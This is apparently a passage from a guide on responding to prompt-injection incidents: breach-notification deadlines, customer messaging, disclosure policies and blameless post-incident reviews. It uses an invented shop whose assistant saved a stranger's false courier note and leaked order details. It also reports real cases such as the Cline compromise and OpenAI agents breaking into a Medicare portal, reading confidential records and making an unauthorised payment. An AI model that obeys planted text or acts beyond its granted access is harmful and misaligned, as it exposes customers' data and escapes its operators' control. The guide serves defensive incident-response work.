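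Reporting every doubtful event has drawbacks. Customers who receive frequent warnings about harm that probably never happened may ignore the one that matters, and authorities have limited staff. These concerns are behind the proposal to raise the EU's reporting threshold to high risk. Even with a higher threshold, a company with a gap in its logs would still have to judge how serious the unrecorded activity might have been.

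### When each clock starts in the invented incident

Suppose the shop runs its European business from an office in Dublin, and the 41 customers live in the EU and the United States.

| Whom to tell | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The Irish data protection authority | Tuesday at 14:31 | Friday at 14:31 |
| The affected customers in the EU | Tuesday at 14:31 | Without undue delay; Tuesday evening is realistic |
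| US customers and state authorities | In most states, never | None, but the customers should get the same message |
| Authorities under NIS2, DORA, CIRCIA, Article 73 and SB 53 | Never | None |
| The model provider and the shop's insurer | When the contract specifies, often on discovery | As the contract specifies |

The GDPR deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of a breach, which the Board interprets as having a "reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. The first customer's details left at 08:44, and a complaint at 14:20 gave the shop a reason to investigate. The shop became aware at 14:31, when the support lead found an order forwarded to an address that wasn't the courier's. It can't wait to report until it has counted the affected customers, but the GDPR allows it to send an incomplete report and add details later. If it reports late, it has to explain why.

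The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If nobody had read the customer's email until Thursday, the shop could argue that it became aware only then, but the authority might well ask why nobody was checking the address set up for such reports.

Customers need to hear before the authority does. The attacker is already phoning people and asking for money, so the risk to them is high, and a warning on Friday would be too late for anyone who paid on Wednesday. If the proposed EU reform were law, the shop would have until Saturday afternoon to notify the authority. It would still have to report, because this breach meets the reform's higher threshold.

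### What to tell customers, business clients and the provider

An accurate message is difficult to write when the company has closed one route and the model remains open to manipulation. "We have fixed the vulnerability" would be false. "We have found no evidence of misuse" is true of any company that hasn't looked, so it means something only alongside what the company checked. The shop could write:

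> On Tuesday our AI assistant sent your name, address, phone number and the list of items in your order to someone pretending to be our courier. It did not send card details or passwords. At least one customer has since had a call demanding a redelivery fee. If anyone phones you about this order, please hang up and call the number on our website. Our assistant told you the courier would contact you, and that was wrong. We have switched off the tool that sent your details. False messages can still mislead AI assistants, including ours, so the tool will stay off until it can send only to a fixed list of addresses.

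In the last sentence, the shop promises a limit in code, a promise it can keep, without promising anything about how the model will behave. A person should write and check the message, and ordinary code should send it. The shop also needs someone to answer calls to the number it gives.

The authority needs more detail, including the kinds of data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken. Bruder and colleagues warn that officials may have little experience of such incidents, and that companies may struggle to explain a cause they can't fully confirm. The shop can explain the incident most clearly by describing the sequence of events. A stranger's email became a saved note, the model treated the note as true, and no code checked the address. The GDPR does not require the shop to explain why the model treated the note as true.

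A company that runs an AI feature for other businesses must also tell those businesses about a breach. If the shop provided its assistant to 200 smaller shops, those shops would usually be responsible for their own customers' data, and the GDPR would require the shop, as their supplier, to notify them without undue delay. Many contracts set a limit of 24 or 48 hours. In the Board's view, each small shop becomes aware of the breach when the supplier informs it, so its 72 hours start then. Each would need a list of its own affected customers, the data involved and a contact, but not other shops' records.

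The model provider may recognise the attack from elsewhere, although it can't warn the 41 customers. The shop should send it the request identifiers, the times, the exact model version and the hostile text, clearly marked as hostile so nobody pastes it into an assistant. The shop should leave out customers' details and repeat its request that the provider preserve records.

### Two cases of late or indirect notice

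In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending, and no attacker was involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
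| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Kobie (2026) reports the government's anger in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under a 72-hour rule starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have sent a first notice by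 15 August and the details later.

The agency also lost time. The email waited about 35 hours, and Information Age found that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after it arrived. A company that has to tell another organisation about a breach should therefore phone someone as well as emailing a public inbox, and keep trying until a named person confirms receipt.

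OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It also listed what the model did access, including parts of internal program files, so the agency had details it could check.

Several Indian companies learned of similar intrusions only when the model providers voluntarily disclosed them. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* reported on 17 October 2026 that agents under evaluation had exceeded their assigned permissions and read confidential business records.

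Reporting laws work badly in such cases, because a deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company notices nothing. India's rules give organisations six hours to tell the national response team after they notice an incident or are told about it, so an email from a provider could start the six hours. If staff check that inbox only once a day, the deadline may pass before anyone reads the email.

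### How outside researchers should report flaws

The same inbox may receive reports from researchers, who often find an injection flaw before an attacker does. PromptArmor got a case number for its Rovo finding and then, by its account, silence, after which it published. In the Cline case, someone used a published flaw within eight days. A company can make a better outcome more likely if it publishes a short policy before launch, with:

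- a contact address in a security.txt file, which sits at a standard place on a website and tells researchers whom to write to
- a statement that prompt injection is in scope, with examples of the harm the company most wants to hear about
- test accounts with dummy customers, so that nobody needs to touch real data
- a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy
- a deadline for a first human reply, and an agreed date for publication.

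At the invented shop, these reports should go to the address that only people read, because they normally contain a working attack.

Researchers should send the exact text of the attack, the time, the channel, and how many of their attempts worked. The team shouldn't reject a report just because the team can't reproduce the attack. It can look up the researcher's session in the log to see what happened. If that session exposed a real customer's data, the company may also have to report a breach, even though the researcher meant no harm.

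### Whether injection flaws deserve identifiers and rewards

Companies and researchers disagree about what counts as a flaw. A CVE identifier, like the one EchoLeak received, gives a weakness a common name and usually points to the version that fixes it. Some companies argue that prompt injection fits this system badly because it is a known property of language models. An attacker can reword a hostile email endlessly, so each wording could receive its own identifier, and no version of the product would fix them all. Paying a reward for each wording would also do little to make the product safer. David C's description of models as inherently confusable lends this position some support.

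Researchers can reply that a product contains more than its model. EchoLeak depended on a link filter that missed a valid notation and a chat window that loaded remote images, and Microsoft could fix both. Customers had nothing to install, but they still learned from the vulnerability identifier that their assistant had been open to data theft. OWASP drew many of its incident records from public vulnerability databases, so a flaw may never be counted if the vendor dismisses it as normal behaviour and refuses an identifier. A researcher who gets neither credit nor payment also has less reason to report privately.

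Vendors tend to judge an injection by what it achieved. Google's reward programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that act on a victim's account or steal data, but not for jailbreaks. Atlassian's bounty for the one-click Rovo flaw fits this pattern because the attack could extract data.

The most workable rule is to treat a missing or broken control as the vulnerability and the model's susceptibility to deception as the condition that exposes it. At the invented shop, a model misled by a false note about a courier would not receive an identifier, and all rewordings of the note would count as one finding. A tool that sends order details to any address the model supplies would count as a vulnerability. If the shop sold that software to other companies, they would need an identifier to find out whether they ran the affected version. An identifier is of little use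 if only the shop runs the assistant, but the shop could still pay the researcher.

That rule does not cover harm caused by the assistant's text alone. Someone might find a prompt that reliably makes the assistant tell customers a damaged kettle is safe, without bypassing any control in code. The shop should accept a report of this problem and act on it quickly, whether or not it pays a reward.

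## Reviewing a prompt-injection incident afterwards

The invented shop has warned its 41 customers and switched most of the assistant back on. The tool that forwards order details to couriers stays off until a post-incident review establishes why none of the safeguards prevented the incident and what must change before the shop switches the tool back on.

### From the first meeting to the last check

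CoSAI advises teams to hold the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. If they meet sooner, the responders are still tired and the tests are unfinished. If they wait much longer, people forget why they acted as they did, and the company may have started deleting logs. The shop's incident happened on Tuesday 2 June and refunds resumed two days later, so the shop schedules the review for Thursday 11 June. Urgent repairs go ahead in the meantime.

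The meeting needs the on-call engineer, the support lead, the developer who added the tool, the head of customer service and the director responsible for personal data. Someone who played no part in the incident should lead the meeting. CoSAI's example table lists the AI engineer as responsible for the report, but in a small company that engineer probably built the feature. The engineer can supply the facts while someone else writes the conclusions. Before the meeting, all participants should write down what they saw and did, because people tend to adjust their memories to fit each other's.

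The work then goes in this order:

1. Build a timeline from the logs.
2. Look for causes by asking what should have stopped the attack at each link.
3. Replay the attack on a test copy to learn how often it works.
4. Agree on actions, each with an owner, a date and a test.
5. Check some months later that the changes still work.

CoSAI's timeline runs from detection to resolution. A timeline for a prompt injection should start earlier, with the decisions that connected hostile text to a dangerous tool. It also helps to give the evidence for each row, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a record. The shop's timeline begins like this:

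| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | The release team turns a block on unapproved changes into a warning that developers can dismiss | Change record of the release software |
| 28 May | A developer releases the forwarding tool and dismisses the warning | Release log |
| 2 June, 08:31 | The assistant saves the false note about the courier | Raw output, and the tool's store of notes |
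| 2 June, 08:44 | The first customer's details leave | Mail server |

### What "blameless" means

In a blameless review, the participants assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made a harmful decision look sensible. At the shop, the developer ignored a security warning that read "Settings have changed. Continue?", which developers saw every time anyone reworded a prompt. The release team had removed the block because it held up small fixes for days. Reviewers looking for someone to blame would find only that the developer ignored a warning, and recommend training. Another developer in a hurry would probably have dismissed the warning too, so disciplining this one would leave the shop just as exposed.

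Under this approach, people are still responsible for repairing the damage, since every action has a named owner, and the person who accepted the risk at launch still answers for it. Theft and the destruction of evidence belong in a separate disciplinary process, and the company should say so before anything happens. Some managers worry that the approach excuses carelessness, which is a more justified concern when people leave senior staff's decisions out of a review to be polite. If a director had refused to pay for a reviewer, the report would have to record that.

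The strongest reason to review the incident without blame is that people explain less when they expect punishment. The release log shows that the developer dismissed the warning, but only the developer can explain why.

### Why "the model was fooled" is not an adequate cause

In every successful prompt injection, the model follows the attacker's instructions, so naming that as the cause doesn't help the team decide what to change. OWASP advises investigators to identify where the compromise began, how the attack arrived and what path it took. To find the causes, the team can then assume at each step of that path that the model obeyed the attacker completely, and ask which control should have stopped the attack anyway.

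| Link in the invented attack | What should have stopped it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email becomes a saved note | The rule that the assistant saves only values from a list | The tool kept its notes in a separate store |
| Other customers' sessions read the note | The separation of customers' data | The tool showed each note to every session involving the same courier |
| The model supplies the attacker's address | A fixed list of couriers' addresses | Nobody had written one |
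| Order details leave the company | The rule that mail goes only to the address on the account | The tool had its own mail credential |
| The leak continues for six hours | The alert for a new destination | It watched only the assistant's own mail account |
| Messages leave after the shutdown | An off switch that code checks before each action | The tool had none, and its queue kept running |

Most of these controls already applied to the rest of the assistant, but the new tool bypassed them. The main cause is therefore that the shop added the tool without a new review. It could do this because unapproved changes, which had previously been blocked, now triggered only a warning.

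The shop can test whether a review would have caught the problem by giving the tool's original design to a reviewer who hasn't heard about the incident. People who know what went wrong can easily assume that a review would have caught it. If the new reviewer also overlooks the unrestricted address, the shop has to improve its reviews as well as require them.

CoSAI sorts causes into design flaws, errors in building a control, operational failures and new attack techniques. The shop had a design flaw in the tool and an operational failure in its releases. Poisoned memory was already on OWASP's list of agent risks, so the attack was not a new technique, even though the email contained a false claim and no command. A team that blames a new technique may conclude that there was nothing it could have done.

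### Actions that someone else can test

"Be more careful with new tools" is a poor action because nobody can tell when it is finished. Each of the shop's actions has a test that someone other than its owner carries out.

| Action | Owner | Due | Test by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every new tool until a reviewer approves it, and let wording changes through once the automated tests pass | Release engineer | 12 June | Try to release a dummy tool |
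| Take couriers' addresses from a fixed list | The tool's developer | 19 June | Call the tool with 20 other addresses |
| Save only listed values, and show them only to the customer who supplied them | The tool's developer | 19 June | Save a distinctive word for one dummy customer and look for it in another's prompts |
| Add an off switch that also stops the queue | On-call lead | 19 June | Queue 50 dummy messages, use the switch and count what leaves |
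| Send all tools' mail through one checkpoint with one set of rules and alerts | Platform engineer | 10 July | Give a dummy tool its own credential and try to avoid the checkpoint |

The first action addresses why the release team removed the block. If the shop only restored it, small fixes would pile up again and someone would probably turn it off once more. The same people should repeat all five tests in September, because someone weakened the original block just a week after the full launch.

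### Replaying the attack

Replaying an attack shows how often it works and whether a repair has changed that. The shop restores the prompt, settings, saved notes and model version of 2 June on the test copy. It sends the original email from the log, has a dummy customer ask about a late parcel, and checks the dummy mail server for order details sent to the attacker's address. It has to reset the notes before every run, because the false note left by the first successful attack would otherwise make every later run look successful too.

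Suppose the attack works in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%. One failed rerun would therefore have proved almost nothing.

At 7%, an attacker's first email would probably have failed, so the shop searches its logs for earlier attempts. It finds nine similar emails between 30 May and 1 June, all with false claims about couriers that the assistant didn't save. The team adds them to the timeline, which moves the start of the attack back three days.

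The next table compares two possible repairs, a warning in the system prompt and a fixed list of addresses in code. The 20 variants reword or translate the original, name other couriers, or arrive in an attachment. The shop runs each variant ten times.

| Replay at the invented shop | Model saves the false note | Details reach an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Original email, no repair | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
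| Original email, warning in the prompt | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 20 variants, warning in the prompt | 9 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| 20 variants, fixed address list and no warning | 16 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The second row is clean, but by the calculation used for clean test results, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%. The bigger problem is that the warning stopped the wording the team was working from, while variants still worked 4.5% of the time.

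With the address list, the model accepts the false claim as readily as before, but no details leave. Code enforces that zero, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs. The review should report both columns, because a team that recorded only the last one would not notice how much now depends on a single list.

### When the provider has changed the model

A replay explains the incident only if it uses the model version that was running at the time. If the provider still offers that version, the shop should test it to understand the incident and test the current version to decide whether the tool can return. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the shop can no longer measure how likely the attack was to work in June. It has to rely on the raw outputs in its log and say in the report that the attack's success rate is unknown.

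Suppose the attack succeeds in only 2 of 200 runs on the new model. That would be a real improvement, but the shop didn't cause it and can't make it last. The next version may be more vulnerable, so the shop still has to add the address list.

### The Cline compromise

Readers can follow a real review through two first-hand accounts of the Cline incident. In February 2026, an intruder altered Cline, an AI coding tool, so that it installed a second AI agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's findings, and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) gives the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had reported the flaw. Two outside sources add some dates: *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, whose timeline cites public records for many of its rows, and Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity.

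| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds a bot that reads problem reports from the public and can run commands | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then follows up three times without a useful answer | Khan |
| 31 January to 3 February | A stranger opens and closes test reports, and Cline's nightly releases fail in a suspicious way | *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*; Khan |
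| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes, but while replacing its publishing credentials it deletes the wrong one | Cline |
| 10 February | An anonymous writer tells Khan that they hold working credentials, and he warns Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every credential | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses the surviving credential to publish the altered release | Cline |
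| 17 February, 11:40 UTC | StepSecurity's monitor flags the release | Likhith |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version | Cline |

Clock times also need care, because sources may use different time zones. Cline gives the time of its repair as 11:23 a.m. Pacific time, while Likhith gives the time of the alert as 11:40 UTC. Merging the two without converting them would place the alert 17 minutes after the repair, when it came nearly eight hours before.

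Neither account proves how the intruder got in. Cline describes what an attacker could have done through the bot, and Khan calls the bot the most obvious route but says the first step is unclear. The dates suggest that the theft came before Khan published, because the suspicious failures started more than a week before publication and the bot was gone half an hour after it. If so, the eight days between publication and the altered release would show how long a stolen credential stayed valid, not how long an attacker needs to exploit a published flaw.

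"The model was fooled" would be a true description of what Khan found. He replayed the attack in his own copy of the project, on the same dated version of Claude that the bot used, and it obeyed in every attempt. A more resistant model would have lowered the odds, but anyone with a free GitHub account could have kept opening reports. Supposing full obedience leads to causes that Cline could do something about:

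- The bot could run any command a stranger talked it into. Cline removed it and says any future automation will only read, with no access to a command line.
- The bot's jobs shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the jobs that published releases. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use it.
- The credential for experimental releases could also publish real ones, and it lasted until someone cancelled it. Publishing to npm, the public registry that carried the altered release, now relies on a proof of identity from the build system, with no long-lived credential to steal.
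- Staff confirmed the deletion on a management page that didn't list the exposed credential. They now have to test the old credential itself.

The last repair applies to any incident, and the invented shop's on-call engineer had already worked that way.

Cline admits its failures plainly and blames no individual employee. It separates finished changes from unfinished ones and explains how it checked every release since the bot's introduction across four distribution channels. It found no other unauthorised release.

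The public review also has gaps. It omits the anonymous warning of 10 February and the assurance Cline gave the next day, which together show that the company had a week to find the surviving credential. In a message that Khan reproduces, Cline concedes that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. In the review, Cline promises response deadlines for future reports but doesn't explain why one report went unanswered for 39 days, and it gives no dates for unfinished actions. Cline may have covered these points in an internal version, where owners and deadlines matter most.

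### Searching for the same flaw elsewhere

An incident reveals one instance of a flaw that the company may have repeated elsewhere. Cline removed caches from all its jobs that handled publishing credentials, and checked a plugin whose credentials the flaw had never exposed. The invented shop should look for any tool that lets a model choose a destination, any saved text that passes between customers, and any credential that bypasses the shared mail rules. It should check code and permission lists, because the teams responsible may not know they have built any of these. For example, the developer of the forwarding tool didn't think of its delivery notes as memory.

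The shop also adds the original email, its variants and the forbidden tool calls to its automated tests. It then has to revisit the launch decision because of the new tool. Nobody had accepted the risk of sending customers' addresses to a stranger, so the director responsible for personal data must now either accept the reduced risk or refuse to let the tool return.

The nine failed emails are worth a short review of their own, because nothing in the shop's code stopped them. A rejection by the code would have been evidence that a control works, but when the model's behaviour is the only protection, the next attempt may succeed. A one-page review can establish what would have happened if one of these had. A team that had reviewed the first of those emails on 30 May could have turned off the forwarding tool three days before it leaked anything.

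Such cases are hard to find because they trigger no refusals. The shop can search its logs each week for claims like those in known attacks and give staff an easy way to report odd emails.

### Useful measures

Three intervals show where a response lost time.

| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first harm | The moment someone recognises it | 5 hours 47 minutes |
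| Time to contain | Recognition | The moment the harm can't continue | 16 minutes |
| Time to scope | Recognition | A complete list of who and what it affected | Under 3 hours |

The tool could leak for 363 minutes, and 347 of those passed before anyone noticed. Halving the remaining 16 minutes, which containment took, would have shortened the exposure by only eight. An alert on the first message to an unknown address could have limited the leak to a few customers, so the shared mail checkpoint would help more than a faster shutdown. In the Cline incident, StepSecurity flagged the altered release within 14 minutes, but users could install it for about eight hours, so Cline would have gained most from a way for outsiders to reach someone who could act.

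These measures can mislead when they become targets. A target for scoping rewards teams that stop searching early. A target for detection can discourage a company from examining old records, since any incident it finds there counts as a late discovery. For example, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during testing on 26 June, and that OpenAI discovered it in September. That delay of more than two months is poor, but a company that never examined its old records would have had no delay to report. A company with only a few incidents a year should also list the times separately, because an average of three incidents is not very informative.

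### Where to share the lessons

CoSAI calls information sharing one of defenders' greatest advantages, because a timely account of one attack helps other defenders prevent the next one. Different parts of the account suit different outlets.

The shop could report the attack method to MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, describing how a false claim about a supplier persisted as a saved note and redirected other customers' data. OWASP also suggests reporting to industry groups that exchange threat information, and advises companies to remove identifying details first.

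A public incident database records what happened and who was harmed. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Cline compromise, *Incident 1680*, collects five reports, including Cline's own responses, and marks unconfirmed claims with words such as "reportedly" and "alleged". The database also accepts near misses. Incidents normally need to have been reported elsewhere first, except for variants of a known incident, so the shop would have to publish its own account or find a known incident that closely matches its own.

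Vulnerability databases serve people who run the affected software. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) contains the advisory Cline published two days after the altered release, in a form that programs can check automatically. The shop has no such users, so it doesn't need to submit an advisory to one of these databases.

### What keeps companies from sharing

CoSAI mentions that the work of removing personal data, which privacy law requires, discourages companies from disclosing incidents. Companies may also fear lawsuits, lost customers and copycats. The risk of copycats justifies withholding the exact text of an attack, but the shop can withhold the email and still explain that its tool accepted any address.

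Anonymity can help companies share incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes two cases that companies shared without their names. METR warns that public accounts often lack detail, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or never noticed.

A company may also decide that an incident adds nothing new. In September 2026 a report by outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had misused a German wiki. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that nobody yet had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A member of Congress said that OpenAI had earlier refused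 to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of cases like its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the disclosure procedure OpenAI announced on 16 September. Any employee may flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

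OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most concern agents that misbehaved without an attacker, so they are little help in judging how often prompt injection works, but some are good examples of cause analysis. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI reported both the misbehaviour and a flaw in the automated grader scoring the model's work, which didn't consistently mark the bypass as wrong. This matters because grading can teach a model to repeat what it did. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since improved the grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

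OpenAI still decides what counts as a case, and legal or security concerns can delay the details. A product company could adopt the useful parts with little effort by letting any employee propose a disclosure, setting the deadline before it has anything to disclose, and recording why whenever it decides not to publish.
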